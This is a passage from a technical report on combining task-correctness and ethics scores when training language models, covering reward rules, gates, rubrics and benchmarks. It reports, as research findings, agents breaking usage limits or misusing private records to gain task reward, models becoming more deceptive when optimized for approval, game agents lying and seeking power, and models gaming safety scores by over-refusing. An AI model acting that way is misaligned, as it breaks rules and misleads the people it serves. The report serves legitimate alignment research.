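| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward minus penalty |
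|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs that finished the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done when the agent had wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Each figure comes from 48 attempts, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. The penalized model also used extra requests when it had permission to, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service. This is probably the most direct evidence that this kind of ethics score can work, because the check covered the agent's whole history and not just its final output. However, a program could detect every violation in this case, and few ethical standards are that easy to check.

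Shen also applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules, and it removed only some of the violations. This may be partly because the penalty cancels out in any group where every response breaks the rule. With groups of four, that happens in about a third of groups if the model breaks the rule 75% of the time, and in more than nine in ten if it does so 98% of the time.

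### Normalizing each score first

Group-relative training divides by the spread of the scores, and this can erase differences in a combined score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, illustrate the problem with two responses and two scores of 0 or 1. If one response totals 0 and the other 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, although the better response now wins on both scores. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. The formula used earlier in this report would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

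GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalizes each score within the group before adding the scores together. The response that does better on one score still gets 0.71, but the response that does better on both gets 1.41. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add more scores.

This makes A's lead over D count for more than its lead over C, but it helps less with choosing between B and C. When two responses earn a point on one score only and a third earns a point on the other only, all three total 1. The two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel, and a group made up only of Bs and Cs still gives the model no training signal. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO recovers a signal in this case, but their formula doesn't support this.

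When the group also contains an A, GDPO does separate B from C, but the direction depends on which is rarer. With the standard deviation used in the table of rules, and before the final rescaling, the advantages are:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, C | +1.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| A, B, B, C | +1.58 | −0.42 | −0.73 |

GDPO therefore discourages the use of private records most when it is rare. When it is common, the honest failure gets the larger penalty. A developer trying to train out this behavior would want the opposite, so they would have to give ethics a higher weight.

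In NVIDIA's experiments, GDPO usually beat the plain sum by a modest amount. The researchers trained small models to call software tools, scoring the correctness and the format of each call. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with the sum. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with the sum. The researchers also tried dropping the division by the spread, as the Olmo 3 team did. Accuracy was 29.3%, and the model never learned the format.

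In the mathematics experiments, one score measured whether the answer was right and the other whether the response stayed under 4,000 tokens. On a hard competition exam, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after training on the sum of the two scores, and 29.4% after training with GDPO. Both methods made the responses much shorter, but GDPO avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

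These experiments scored correctness, format, length and software bugs, all of which a program can check, but none scored ethics. An ethics score from raters or a judge model is noisier, and dividing it by its spread can give that noise as much influence on training as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Easy scores and the direction of a gate

Liu and colleagues also found that training favors whichever score is easier to earn. Their models reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. The priority clearly shifted only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

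A gate that let the model earn the length score only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy on the hard exam from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses that were too long from 0.2% to 12.3%. That increase may be acceptable when the second score measures length, but it would be unacceptable if the score measured privacy violations.

The ethics score is often the easier one to raise, because a model can do so by refusing or doing very little. In that case, NVIDIA's approach would count the ethics score only for correct responses, which is the fourth rule in the table and reinforces B. A gate on ethics discourages B but still gives C a small positive advantage, so a model that rarely produces A may learn to be harmless and useless. Developers have to decide which failure worries them more, and they may want different gates for different tasks.

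A gate also needs a sensible reward for responses that fail it. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, scores a run against a rubric only if the agent finishes within its token limit. An unfinished run gets −0.5. A finished run loses 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning, since a model might otherwise drop its reasoning to avoid breaking safety rules. A finished run with no reasoning and a rubric score of 0 therefore gets −0.6, which is lower than the reward for an unfinished run.

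*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) uses a gate against blanket refusal. The model first writes a short hidden plan that labels the request as benign, an attempt to get harmful content, or an attempt to extract confidential instructions. The plan also specifies whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. A safe answer earns +2 if the plan is correct and −0.5 if it isn't, so a model can't earn the main reward by refusing everything. An unsafe answer after a correct plan gets −2, because the model identified the problem and still gave an unsafe answer.

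They compared the gate with a weighted sum of the same component scores on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 300 test prompts of each kind:

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Confidential text leaked | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers, no plan | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Plan, with weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
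| Plan, with gate | 11.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Training on answers alone made the model safer partly by making it refuse more, which supports the suspicion that the safety score is easy to raise. The gated version did better on every measure, and three training runs gave similar results. The difference in leaks is only about two prompts in 300, but the other two differences are substantial.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the gated version adds the gate's score to a weighted sum of the component scores, which also changes the range of possible rewards. After a wrong plan, the gate gives an unsafe answer 0 and a safe answer −0.5, so it scores the unsafe answer higher. The added safety score may reverse this order, but only if its weight is large enough.

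### Preserving priority without a gate

Gates discard information about responses that fail them. Under the ethics gate, B and D get the same score even though one produced a useful list. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a softer rule called PAPO. Developers choose a primary score and a secondary one, and PAPO normalizes each within the group. If the two advantages have the same sign, it adds them. If they conflict, it uses

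$$A = P\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha|S|}{|P|}\right)\right]$$

where $P$ is the primary advantage, $S$ is the secondary one and $\alpha$ sets how much the secondary score counts. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the bracket always stays above zero. The secondary score can shrink the primary advantage almost to nothing but can never reverse its sign.

With ethics as the primary score and $\alpha=1$, the four responses get:

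| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics advantage | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Correctness advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Combined | +2 | −0.24 | +0.24 | −2 |

The order is A, C, B, D, the same as when ranking by ethics first, but B and C are close together. PAPO then normalizes the combined values again. This can change the sign of an advantage, but a response above the group's average on ethics still ranks ahead of one below it.

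That guarantee is relative to the group. In the group B, B, D, D, every ethics advantage is zero, so correctness alone determines the training signal and PAPO reinforces B. Yuan, Diao and colleagues criticize gates for treating all responses that fail the primary test alike. In this group, treating them alike stops the model from learning to misuse the records. So PAPO seems better suited to preferences than to prohibitions.

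Their main tests used correctness as the primary score and brevity as the secondary one. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 59.9% after training with PAPO, 51.0% with a plain sum and 50.9% with GDPO. PAPO also kept more responses within the length limit. Some of the largest gains came from exams with only 30 questions, but PAPO kept its lead when the researchers sampled several answers to each question. They describe GDPO as a gating method, but the version they tested seems to have normalized the scores separately without a gate, so the results don't show that PAPO beats gating.

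They also trained two models that read images, with safety as the primary score and helpfulness as the secondary one. They report that PAPO ranked highest on safety among the methods they compared, including a version of Safe RLHF for images, and at or near the top on helpfulness. This is encouraging, though they scored answers and not an agent's actions along the way.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

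OpenAI used multiplication in the safety training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, which makes the reward 0 however helpful the response is. Borderline violations get scores in between.

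In the table of rules, multiplication gave C and D the same reward. OpenAI's version largely avoids this by defining helpfulness broadly, so that a response can score well by doing what the user asked or by offering something else useful, such as a clear explanation and a safe alternative. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's phone. Working instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. Two refusals might both score 1 for safety, but a bare one might get only 0.1 for helpfulness, while one that explains how to recover one's own locked phone might get 0.6. Multiplying the scores therefore rewards the more helpful refusal. However, the helpfulness score no longer shows whether the model did the task, so it isn't a correctness score in the sense used here.

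Multiplying the two scores acts as a veto only when the safety score is at or near zero. Otherwise, a more helpful response can still outscore a safer one. For example, a fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.4 earns only 0.4.

To test the approach, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. On about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts about sensitive topics, the second version gave safe answers more often to ambiguous requests and about as often to clearly benign or malicious ones. On malicious requests, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the second version's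 answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the second version's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is good evidence for the whole method but little evidence about the effect of multiplying the two scores. The new version was also trained on different example answers and used a different definition of helpfulness, and OpenAI didn't report a version that added the scores. Both reward models based their scores only on the prompt and the final response, so the scores couldn't distinguish A from B.

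### Bending the scores and changing the order of training

Developers can also transform each score before adding them, so that low scores reduce the total more and high scores raise it less. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took the idea from economics, where a loaf of bread is worth more to a starving person than to someone with a full pantry. For harmlessness, they doubled scores below 0 and replaced each score $x$ above 0 with $\ln(x+1)$.

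For example, a response that scores −2 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness has the same total as one that scores 0.5 for both. After the transformation, the harmful response gets −4 + 3 = −1, while the other gets about 0.41 + 0.5 = 0.91. The transformation only helps with graded scores. If harmlessness is always 0 or 1, transforming it only changes the gap between the two values, which is the same as changing the weight on harmlessness.

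On a 2-billion-parameter model, a judge model rated the transformed version more harmless in 75% of untied comparisons, though more than half of all comparisons were ties. Helpfulness was about even, at 52%. But the method seems fragile. When the researchers kept the logarithm but stopped doubling the low scores, the model dodged questions and won only 7% of untied comparisons on helpfulness.

Another option is to train on the task first and add the score for behaviour later. This has worked in simulated robotics, where the behaviour score was for using less energy. Robots that learned the task before the full reward applied did better than robots trained on the full reward from the start, and the results depended less on the exact reward weights.

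This plan is riskier for ethics. A wasteful robot can become more efficient later, but a language model trained on correctness alone learns to use private records whenever they help. Shen's results are consistent with this, since the penalty worked well when it applied from the beginning but only partly when it was added after the model had learned to break the rules. The two experiments weren't designed as a comparison, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

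### Mixing trained models

Developers can train a separate version of the model on each score and combine the versions during text generation, instead of merging the scores before the update. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call their method PRISM in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model.

PRISM trains one version of the model for each score, plus a negative version that learns to produce responses that fail on at least one score. To choose each token, it takes a weighted sum of the positive versions' preferences, with adjustable weights, and subtracts a fraction of the negative version's preferences. All the versions share one underlying network and differ only in a short learned prefix, so they need much less memory than separate models. Generating each token still takes about as much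 computation as running every version.

The main advantage is that developers can change the weights on correctness and ethics after training. The risk is that one version has learned from correctness alone, so anyone who sets the weight on ethics to zero gets a model that was never trained to prefer A to B, except through what the versions share.

On helpfulness and safety, PRISM did slightly better than the alternatives, scoring 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness on one test set, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for a plain sum. More surprisingly, the other methods (sum, product and GDPO) differed from one another by at most 0.08 on that test set and 0.01 on the two others. This is some evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter much.

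One likely explanation is that the training prompts were mostly ordinary instructions, for which a helpful answer is usually harmless too. If the model rarely produces responses like B, rules that treat A the same way will give similar training signals. The same researchers found large differences in tool use, where a model of the same size followed the required format 64% of the time after training on the sum, 88% on the product and 94% with GDPO. Their formula for GDPO also applies the final rescaling within each group instead of across the batch, which would make it less different from the sum.

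### Whether one number is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers have debated more generally whether a single reward is enough. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) proposes that maximizing one reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. It treats problems with several goals as special cases that a general solution would also cover. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith et al., 2022) replies that many real problems involve conflicting goals, that one number can't represent every reasonable way of balancing them, and that an agent built around one number adapts poorly when priorities change.

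The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximizing a reward could produce intelligence. Even if it could, someone would still have to choose the reward. The reply is more relevant to developers who have two scores to combine.

Its clearest mathematical point is that a weighted sum can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose that training could produce any of three models, and that every response from a given model gets the same two scores:

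| Model | Correctness | Ethics | Equally weighted average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Z | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In this example, X scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for ethics, Z scores 0.2 and 1, and Y scores 0.55 on both. Neither X nor Z beats Y on both scores, so a developer could reasonably prefer Y, but no choice of weights gives Y the highest total. If correctness has weight $w$ and ethics has weight $1-w$, X gets $0.2+0.8w$ and Z gets $1-0.8w$. At least one of these is always 0.6 or more, while Y always gets 0.55. Changing $w$ therefore only switches training between favoring X and favoring Z.

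Multiplying the scores does select Y, and the product is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against using a single number.

Defenders of weighted sums can reasonably reply that a model that behaves like X half the time and like Z the other half averages 0.6 on both scores, which is better than Y, and that language models choose their responses at random anyway. But half of that model's responses would have an ethics score of 0.2. Good responses would offset bad ones, as they do under Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, even though respecting one pharmacist's privacy doesn't make up for violating another's.

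A strict priority for ethics is harder to express. If both scores can take any value in a range, no formula that combines them into one number can always rank by ethics first and use correctness only to break ties. Economists have known this since the 1950s. In practice, developers can avoid the problem by rounding. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, multiplying ethics by 101 and adding correctness gives the right order.

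If the ethics score always takes priority, a response with an ethics score of 81 would beat one with 80 even if the first got the task completely wrong and the second got it completely right. Raters and judge models can't reliably distinguish 81 from 80, so noise would often decide the result. It makes more sense to treat every ethics score above some threshold as a pass and compare the passing responses on correctness. The pass rate then depends on how strict the judge is, as it did for the Brazilian essays.

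## Rubrics that score correctness and conduct item by item

With a rubric, a judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion on a list, and a formula turns these decisions into a reward. The judge doesn't have to choose between scores such as 80 and 81.

### From a checklist to a reward

Each criterion is worth a number of points, and criteria that describe faults have negative points. A common formula is

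$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator adds up only the positive points, so a response that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. Faults can push the score below zero. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench scores each conversation this way and limits only the average to the range from 0 to 1, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. Developers who want every reward to fall in that range can replace negative scores with zero.

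Here is a possible rubric for the contact list. Suppose response B took accurate details from private records but told the company it had done this and left out home addresses. Response C used public sources but missed several pharmacists, got some phone numbers wrong and included two branches of a chain.

| Criterion | Points | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Includes every independent pharmacist in the city | +3 | Met | Not met |
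| 2. Gives contact details that match the pharmacies' websites | +3 | Met | Not met |
| 3. Includes businesses that are not independent pharmacies | −2 | Not met | Met |
| **Correctness subtotal** | | **6** | **−2** |
| 4. Tells the company where the details came from | +3 | Met | Met |
| 5. Leaves out home addresses and other details the company doesn't need | +3 | Met | Met |
| 6. Uses private records without permission | −8 | Met | Not met |
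| **Conduct subtotal** | | **−2** | **6** |
| **Total** | | **4** | **4** |

Both responses get 4 of a possible 12 points, or 0.33, so group-relative training gives them the same advantage. The subtotals show whether the model needs to search better or to respect privacy more, which can't be determined from the total alone. The judge has already answered all six questions, so computing the subtotals requires no further judging. Developers can then combine them by any of the rules in the previous section, such as a gate on conduct.

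The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes SedarEval, a method that records additions and deductions separately, as examiners often do. Under this method, B would have 12 points added and 8 deducted, and C would have 6 added and 2 deducted. The separate totals distinguish the two responses but still don't show which one involved bad conduct, because each half of the rubric includes a fault that loses points.

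The point values matter as much as the criteria. If using private records cost 2 points instead of 8, B would score 0.83. Even with the 8-point deduction, B beats an agent that returns an empty list, which scores 0.25 because an empty list contains no home addresses. To ensure that an agent that commits a violation never gets a positive score, the deduction has to be at least as large as the total of the positive points, which is 12 here. HealthBench allows at most 10 points per criterion, so in a rubric with more than 10 positive points, a single violation can't cancel all of them.

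### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this method at OpenAI. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's safety policy into short propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. Sparrow had also used specific rules, but its rule model was trained on more than 14,000 human-labelled conversations. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 responses by hand, to refine the grader's instructions.

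The reward was the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model plus a weighted sum of the grader's probabilities. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write responses of known quality to each prompt, then fitted the weights so that each better response scored at least 1 point higher in total than each worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model gives 3 to instructions for breaking into a phone and 1 to a polite refusal, the weighted sum must be at least 3 points higher for the refusal.

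They compared this with training on human safety ratings and with training on helpfulness alone. Members of the research team judged the responses without seeing which model had written them:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

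F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low if either is low. The rules gave the best balance, but their lead over training on helpfulness alone is small for a test of 353 prompts. The rules' benefit is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-trained model and 98.8% for the one trained on human ratings.

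A flaw in the human ratings also made them look worse than necessary. Only about a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that raters had marked down, and the first model trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers repaired the data before making the comparison in the table, but the same flaw may explain some of the remaining caution. The experiment therefore shows that rules are easier to correct than a large set of ratings, but it is weaker evidence that rules produce better judgments.

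The method depends on a capable grader. Average accuracy on the hand-labelled responses rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests.

### HealthBench

For HealthBench, released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or about ten for each. The physicians came from 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergency referrals, context seeking, global health, health data tasks, expertise-tailored communication, response depth and responding under uncertainty (*Health-SCORE*, 2026). Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

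Developers can calculate a separate score for each axis, as with the subtotals in the contact list rubric, but none of the axes is ethics. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) points out that, in the emergency theme, a model that fails to send someone to hospital can cause harm, and one that sends everybody burdens the health system. A criterion such as "advises calling an ambulance" therefore covers both medical accuracy and care for the patient, and no axis separates an honest mistake from carelessness.

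OpenAI also had physicians judge whether responses met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians judging the same response on the same criterion disagreed 22.5% of the time. Nearly all of these cases had two physicians, and they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65% and kappa a little under 0.4. Breaking a judgment into yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't guarantee agreement.

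Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individuals explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers, and leaving out the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but in only 13% of cases where the medical facts were uncertain, the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. The higher disagreement where information was missing is another reason to give a judge of conduct the agent's full log.

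GPT-4.1, the judge model, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" labels equally, was 0.71, while the physicians' ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. This supports using GPT-4.1 as the judge, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because physicians who often disagree with each other are an imprecise standard.

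### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models, whereas HealthBench's physicians wrote theirs to test models. For each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, a language model read a reference answer and wrote an average of seven or eight criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has one essential criterion for applying the formula and another for recommending the lower dose. A response that did the arithmetic correctly but recommended the full amount would pass the first and fail the second, which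 would show that the error was in the recommendation.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with group-relative training, using 16 responses per question. Compared with a judge that gave each response a single rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric, their best method achieved relative gains of up to 31% in HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science exam. HealthBench uses rubrics for grading, so it may favour models trained on them, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice and doesn't have this bias.

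A further experiment used HealthBench's own prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Basis for the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

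Giving the judge a reference answer alone added nearly 8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added about 4 more. The model's rubrics did as well as the physicians', but only when the model had a good answer to work from.

Gunjal and colleagues tried adding up the criteria with fixed weights, but they got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. A single rating gives no subtotals for correctness and conduct, and it can bring back the halo effect. A compromise would be to show the judge the correctness criteria and the conduct criteria separately and ask for a rating of each, though they didn't test this.

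The pitfalls also made no difference, as the trained model scored 37.2% with or without them. This matters for conduct because many ethical criteria describe things a model should not do. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes are likely. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. They say they phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and gave them positive weight. But a pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric, "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidity too quickly, describes the fault itself, so a positive weight would reward the omission.

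### How developers write rubrics now

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, arrange the methods by how closely the criteria fit the prompt. Constitutional AI applied the same principles to every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses a new list of criteria for each question and reports that a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well. Some newer methods also change the criteria during training. In one, the criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48".

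A fixed rubric gives no training signal once every response meets every criterion, so it helps to change the criteria as the model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a second model to write the criteria and updates it at every step alongside the model it grades.

People still write rubrics where mistakes have serious consequences, but this takes a lot of expert time. *Health-SCORE* reduces the work by grouping similar HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) removes people from the process. A model writes several rubrics, and the system keeps the one that best separates example responses, then adds missing criteria and deletes poor ones. *Rubricon*'s scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's did.

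Selecting criteria that separate responses makes sense for correctness but could be risky for conduct. If none of the example responses used private records, a rule against using them would not separate the responses and might look useless. The rule would matter only later, if training made violations more common.

Companies have started to use rubrics to train their main models, and Shan and Shao cite technical reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The criteria they list for GLM-5's conversations are instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency. None of these concerns conduct, although the companies disclose only part of what they do. Shan and Shao also warn that a rubric can make its writers' values look like an objective standard. In the contact list rubric, the choice between 2 points and 8 for using private records is a moral judgment about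 how much privacy matters, even though it looks like a technical setting.

### Which ethical demands fit on a checklist

Concrete prohibitions, such as a ban on using private records without permission, work well as rubric items because a judge can check them against the log. The same is true of many duties to disclose. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and finance, requires criteria that most readers would judge the same way, and one of its legal categories covers risks and ethical disclosures.

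Tact is harder to break into checklist items, though Mu and colleagues had some success. When a user mentioned self-harm, their rules required an apology that acknowledged the user's feelings. The trained model did this poorly at first but improved after they included about four times as many such prompts. However, a response can apologize and acknowledge the user's feelings but still sound cold.

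*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends defining subjective words with examples, thresholds or decision rules. One of its model rubrics, for an email declining a meeting, gives points for declining and proposing another time, for a greeting and sign-off, and for avoiding negative or insulting language. The rubric is easy to apply consistently, but a curt email could get full marks. Tact also depends on the relationship between the speakers. Shan and Shao mention the honorifics that express this relationship in Japanese and Korean. A criterion written for English may not work in those languages.

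Proportion is hard to score item by item because the value of one act often depends on another. Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague's small error in an expense claim. Speaking privately to the colleague or sending a note to the accounts department would be reasonable, but doing both and telling the manager as well would be excessive. If each step earns points separately, the excessive response scores highest. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that, for creative work, no weighted average of separate items can reproduce a judgment of the whole.

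Rubric writers can add a criterion for the combination, such as −5 for taking more than one of the three steps, so that claim is too strong for rubrics in general. But the writers have to anticipate the combination. A rubric with 23 criteria, the average in MoReBench, has 253 possible pairs, and writers won't check them all.

The same problem is more serious when duties conflict. A rubric can check whether a response mentions both loyalty to a friend and honesty towards an employer, and whether it explains which matters more, but it is much harder to check whether the explanation is good. On MoReBench, the reasoning of 14 models satisfied an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations against one another. Part of this gap probably reflects the models' abilities, but part may come from the criteria, since a model can avoid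 harmful advice by leaving it out but has to make a particular argument to satisfy a criterion about weighing.

### Criteria for each prompt

Criteria written for a particular case can often capture tact and proportion, even if general criteria can't. For example, a rubric's writer can replace the vague "is tactful" with "mentions her father's death before asking about the overdue report". The writer can also weight the criteria to fit the case, because they know whether an expense claim was wrong by £5 or £50,000.

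MoReBench is good evidence that experts can agree on moral criteria when the criteria are specific. Experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed them. When two experts independently checked responses against the criteria, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75, about twice the figure for HealthBench's shared medical criteria. The two benchmarks used different raters and tasks, so specific wording may not explain the whole difference, but the moral subject matter evidently didn't prevent agreement.

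Writing so many criteria may not require many philosophers either. Zhu and Lazar had language models write rubrics for 100 of the scenarios and found that rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' rubrics contained. Rubrics from four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covered 81% to 86%. In a comparison of 100 scenarios chosen to favour the experts, points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered points found only in the experts' by more than two to one. Many of the models' additional points concerned practical advice or how to frame the dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers wouldn't count them as moral considerations.

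These results also show that knowing what matters in a case is different from analyzing it well. The small models covered most of the experts' points when writing rubrics, but their own answers to the same dilemmas scored only 53% to 58%. Zhu and Lazar add that the current rubrics don't test whether the final recommendation follows from the reasoning. A response could therefore mention every item in the rubric, earn nearly full marks and still recommend something that contradicts its own reasoning.

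More specific criteria may be easier to agree on, but they can be less fair because they may penalize good answers that use different arguments. Zhu and Lazar corrected this fault in MoReBench.

Scoring agents is also difficult because the morally important facts may not be in the prompt. Suppose that halfway through its search the agent finds a notice from one pharmacist asking not to appear on any marketing list. A rubric written from the company's request alone would have no criterion for this, so an agent that ignored the notice would lose no points.

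Developers could have a model write extra criteria after reading the agent's log, or add one overall rating of conduct to the specific prohibitions. Mu and colleagues suggest a similar division for essays, with rules for whatever is easy to specify and human preferences for the rest. An overall rating brings back some of the vagueness that the rubric removed. But if developers record it separately, they won't mistake a low rating for a broken rule or miss the use of private records because the rating is high.

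## The argument that separate scores improve oversight

Two scores cost more than one, whether developers pay in raters' time, extra reward models or extra calls to a judge. The main argument for paying is that people can oversee a model better if they can see correctness and ethical quality separately. It has four premises:

1. Separate scores show a trade-off between the two qualities that a single score hides.
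2. Developers can give each quality to the judge best suited to it.
3. When a model goes wrong, developers can trace the fault to one channel, meaning one stream of scores about one quality.
4. Developers can change their priorities without collecting labels again.

All four could be true without improving oversight, because someone still has to look at the scores and act on them.

### A trade-off that one score hides

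The best-known evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It has 134 text-based games in which an agent reads a scene and chooses what to do next. The benchmark counts both the points an agent earns for reaching the game's goals and violations such as lying, stealing and killing, along with power-seeking and harm to other characters. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained without ethical restraint were the best at reaching their goals but behaved the worst.

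Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the test on ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and sets the other two measures at 100 for an agent that chooses at random:

| Agent | Points | Violations | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
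| Language model (Llama 2 7B) | 12.8 | 104 | 98 |
| Same language model, told to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 101 |

A developer who saw only the points would choose the agent trained for points alone. The separate counts show how badly that agent behaved, and that the penalty removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations while reducing points by only 7%.

Violations are counted over a whole game, so an agent that survives longer has more chances to commit them. That probably doesn't explain the gap between the two trained agents, since they earned similar points. But both agents were small networks trained separately for each game, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current language models misbehave.

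Later studies found similar conflicts in language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. Deception and other harm, as measured by GPT-4o, increased in nine of ten cases. After training, social media posts by one of the models, Qwen, beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

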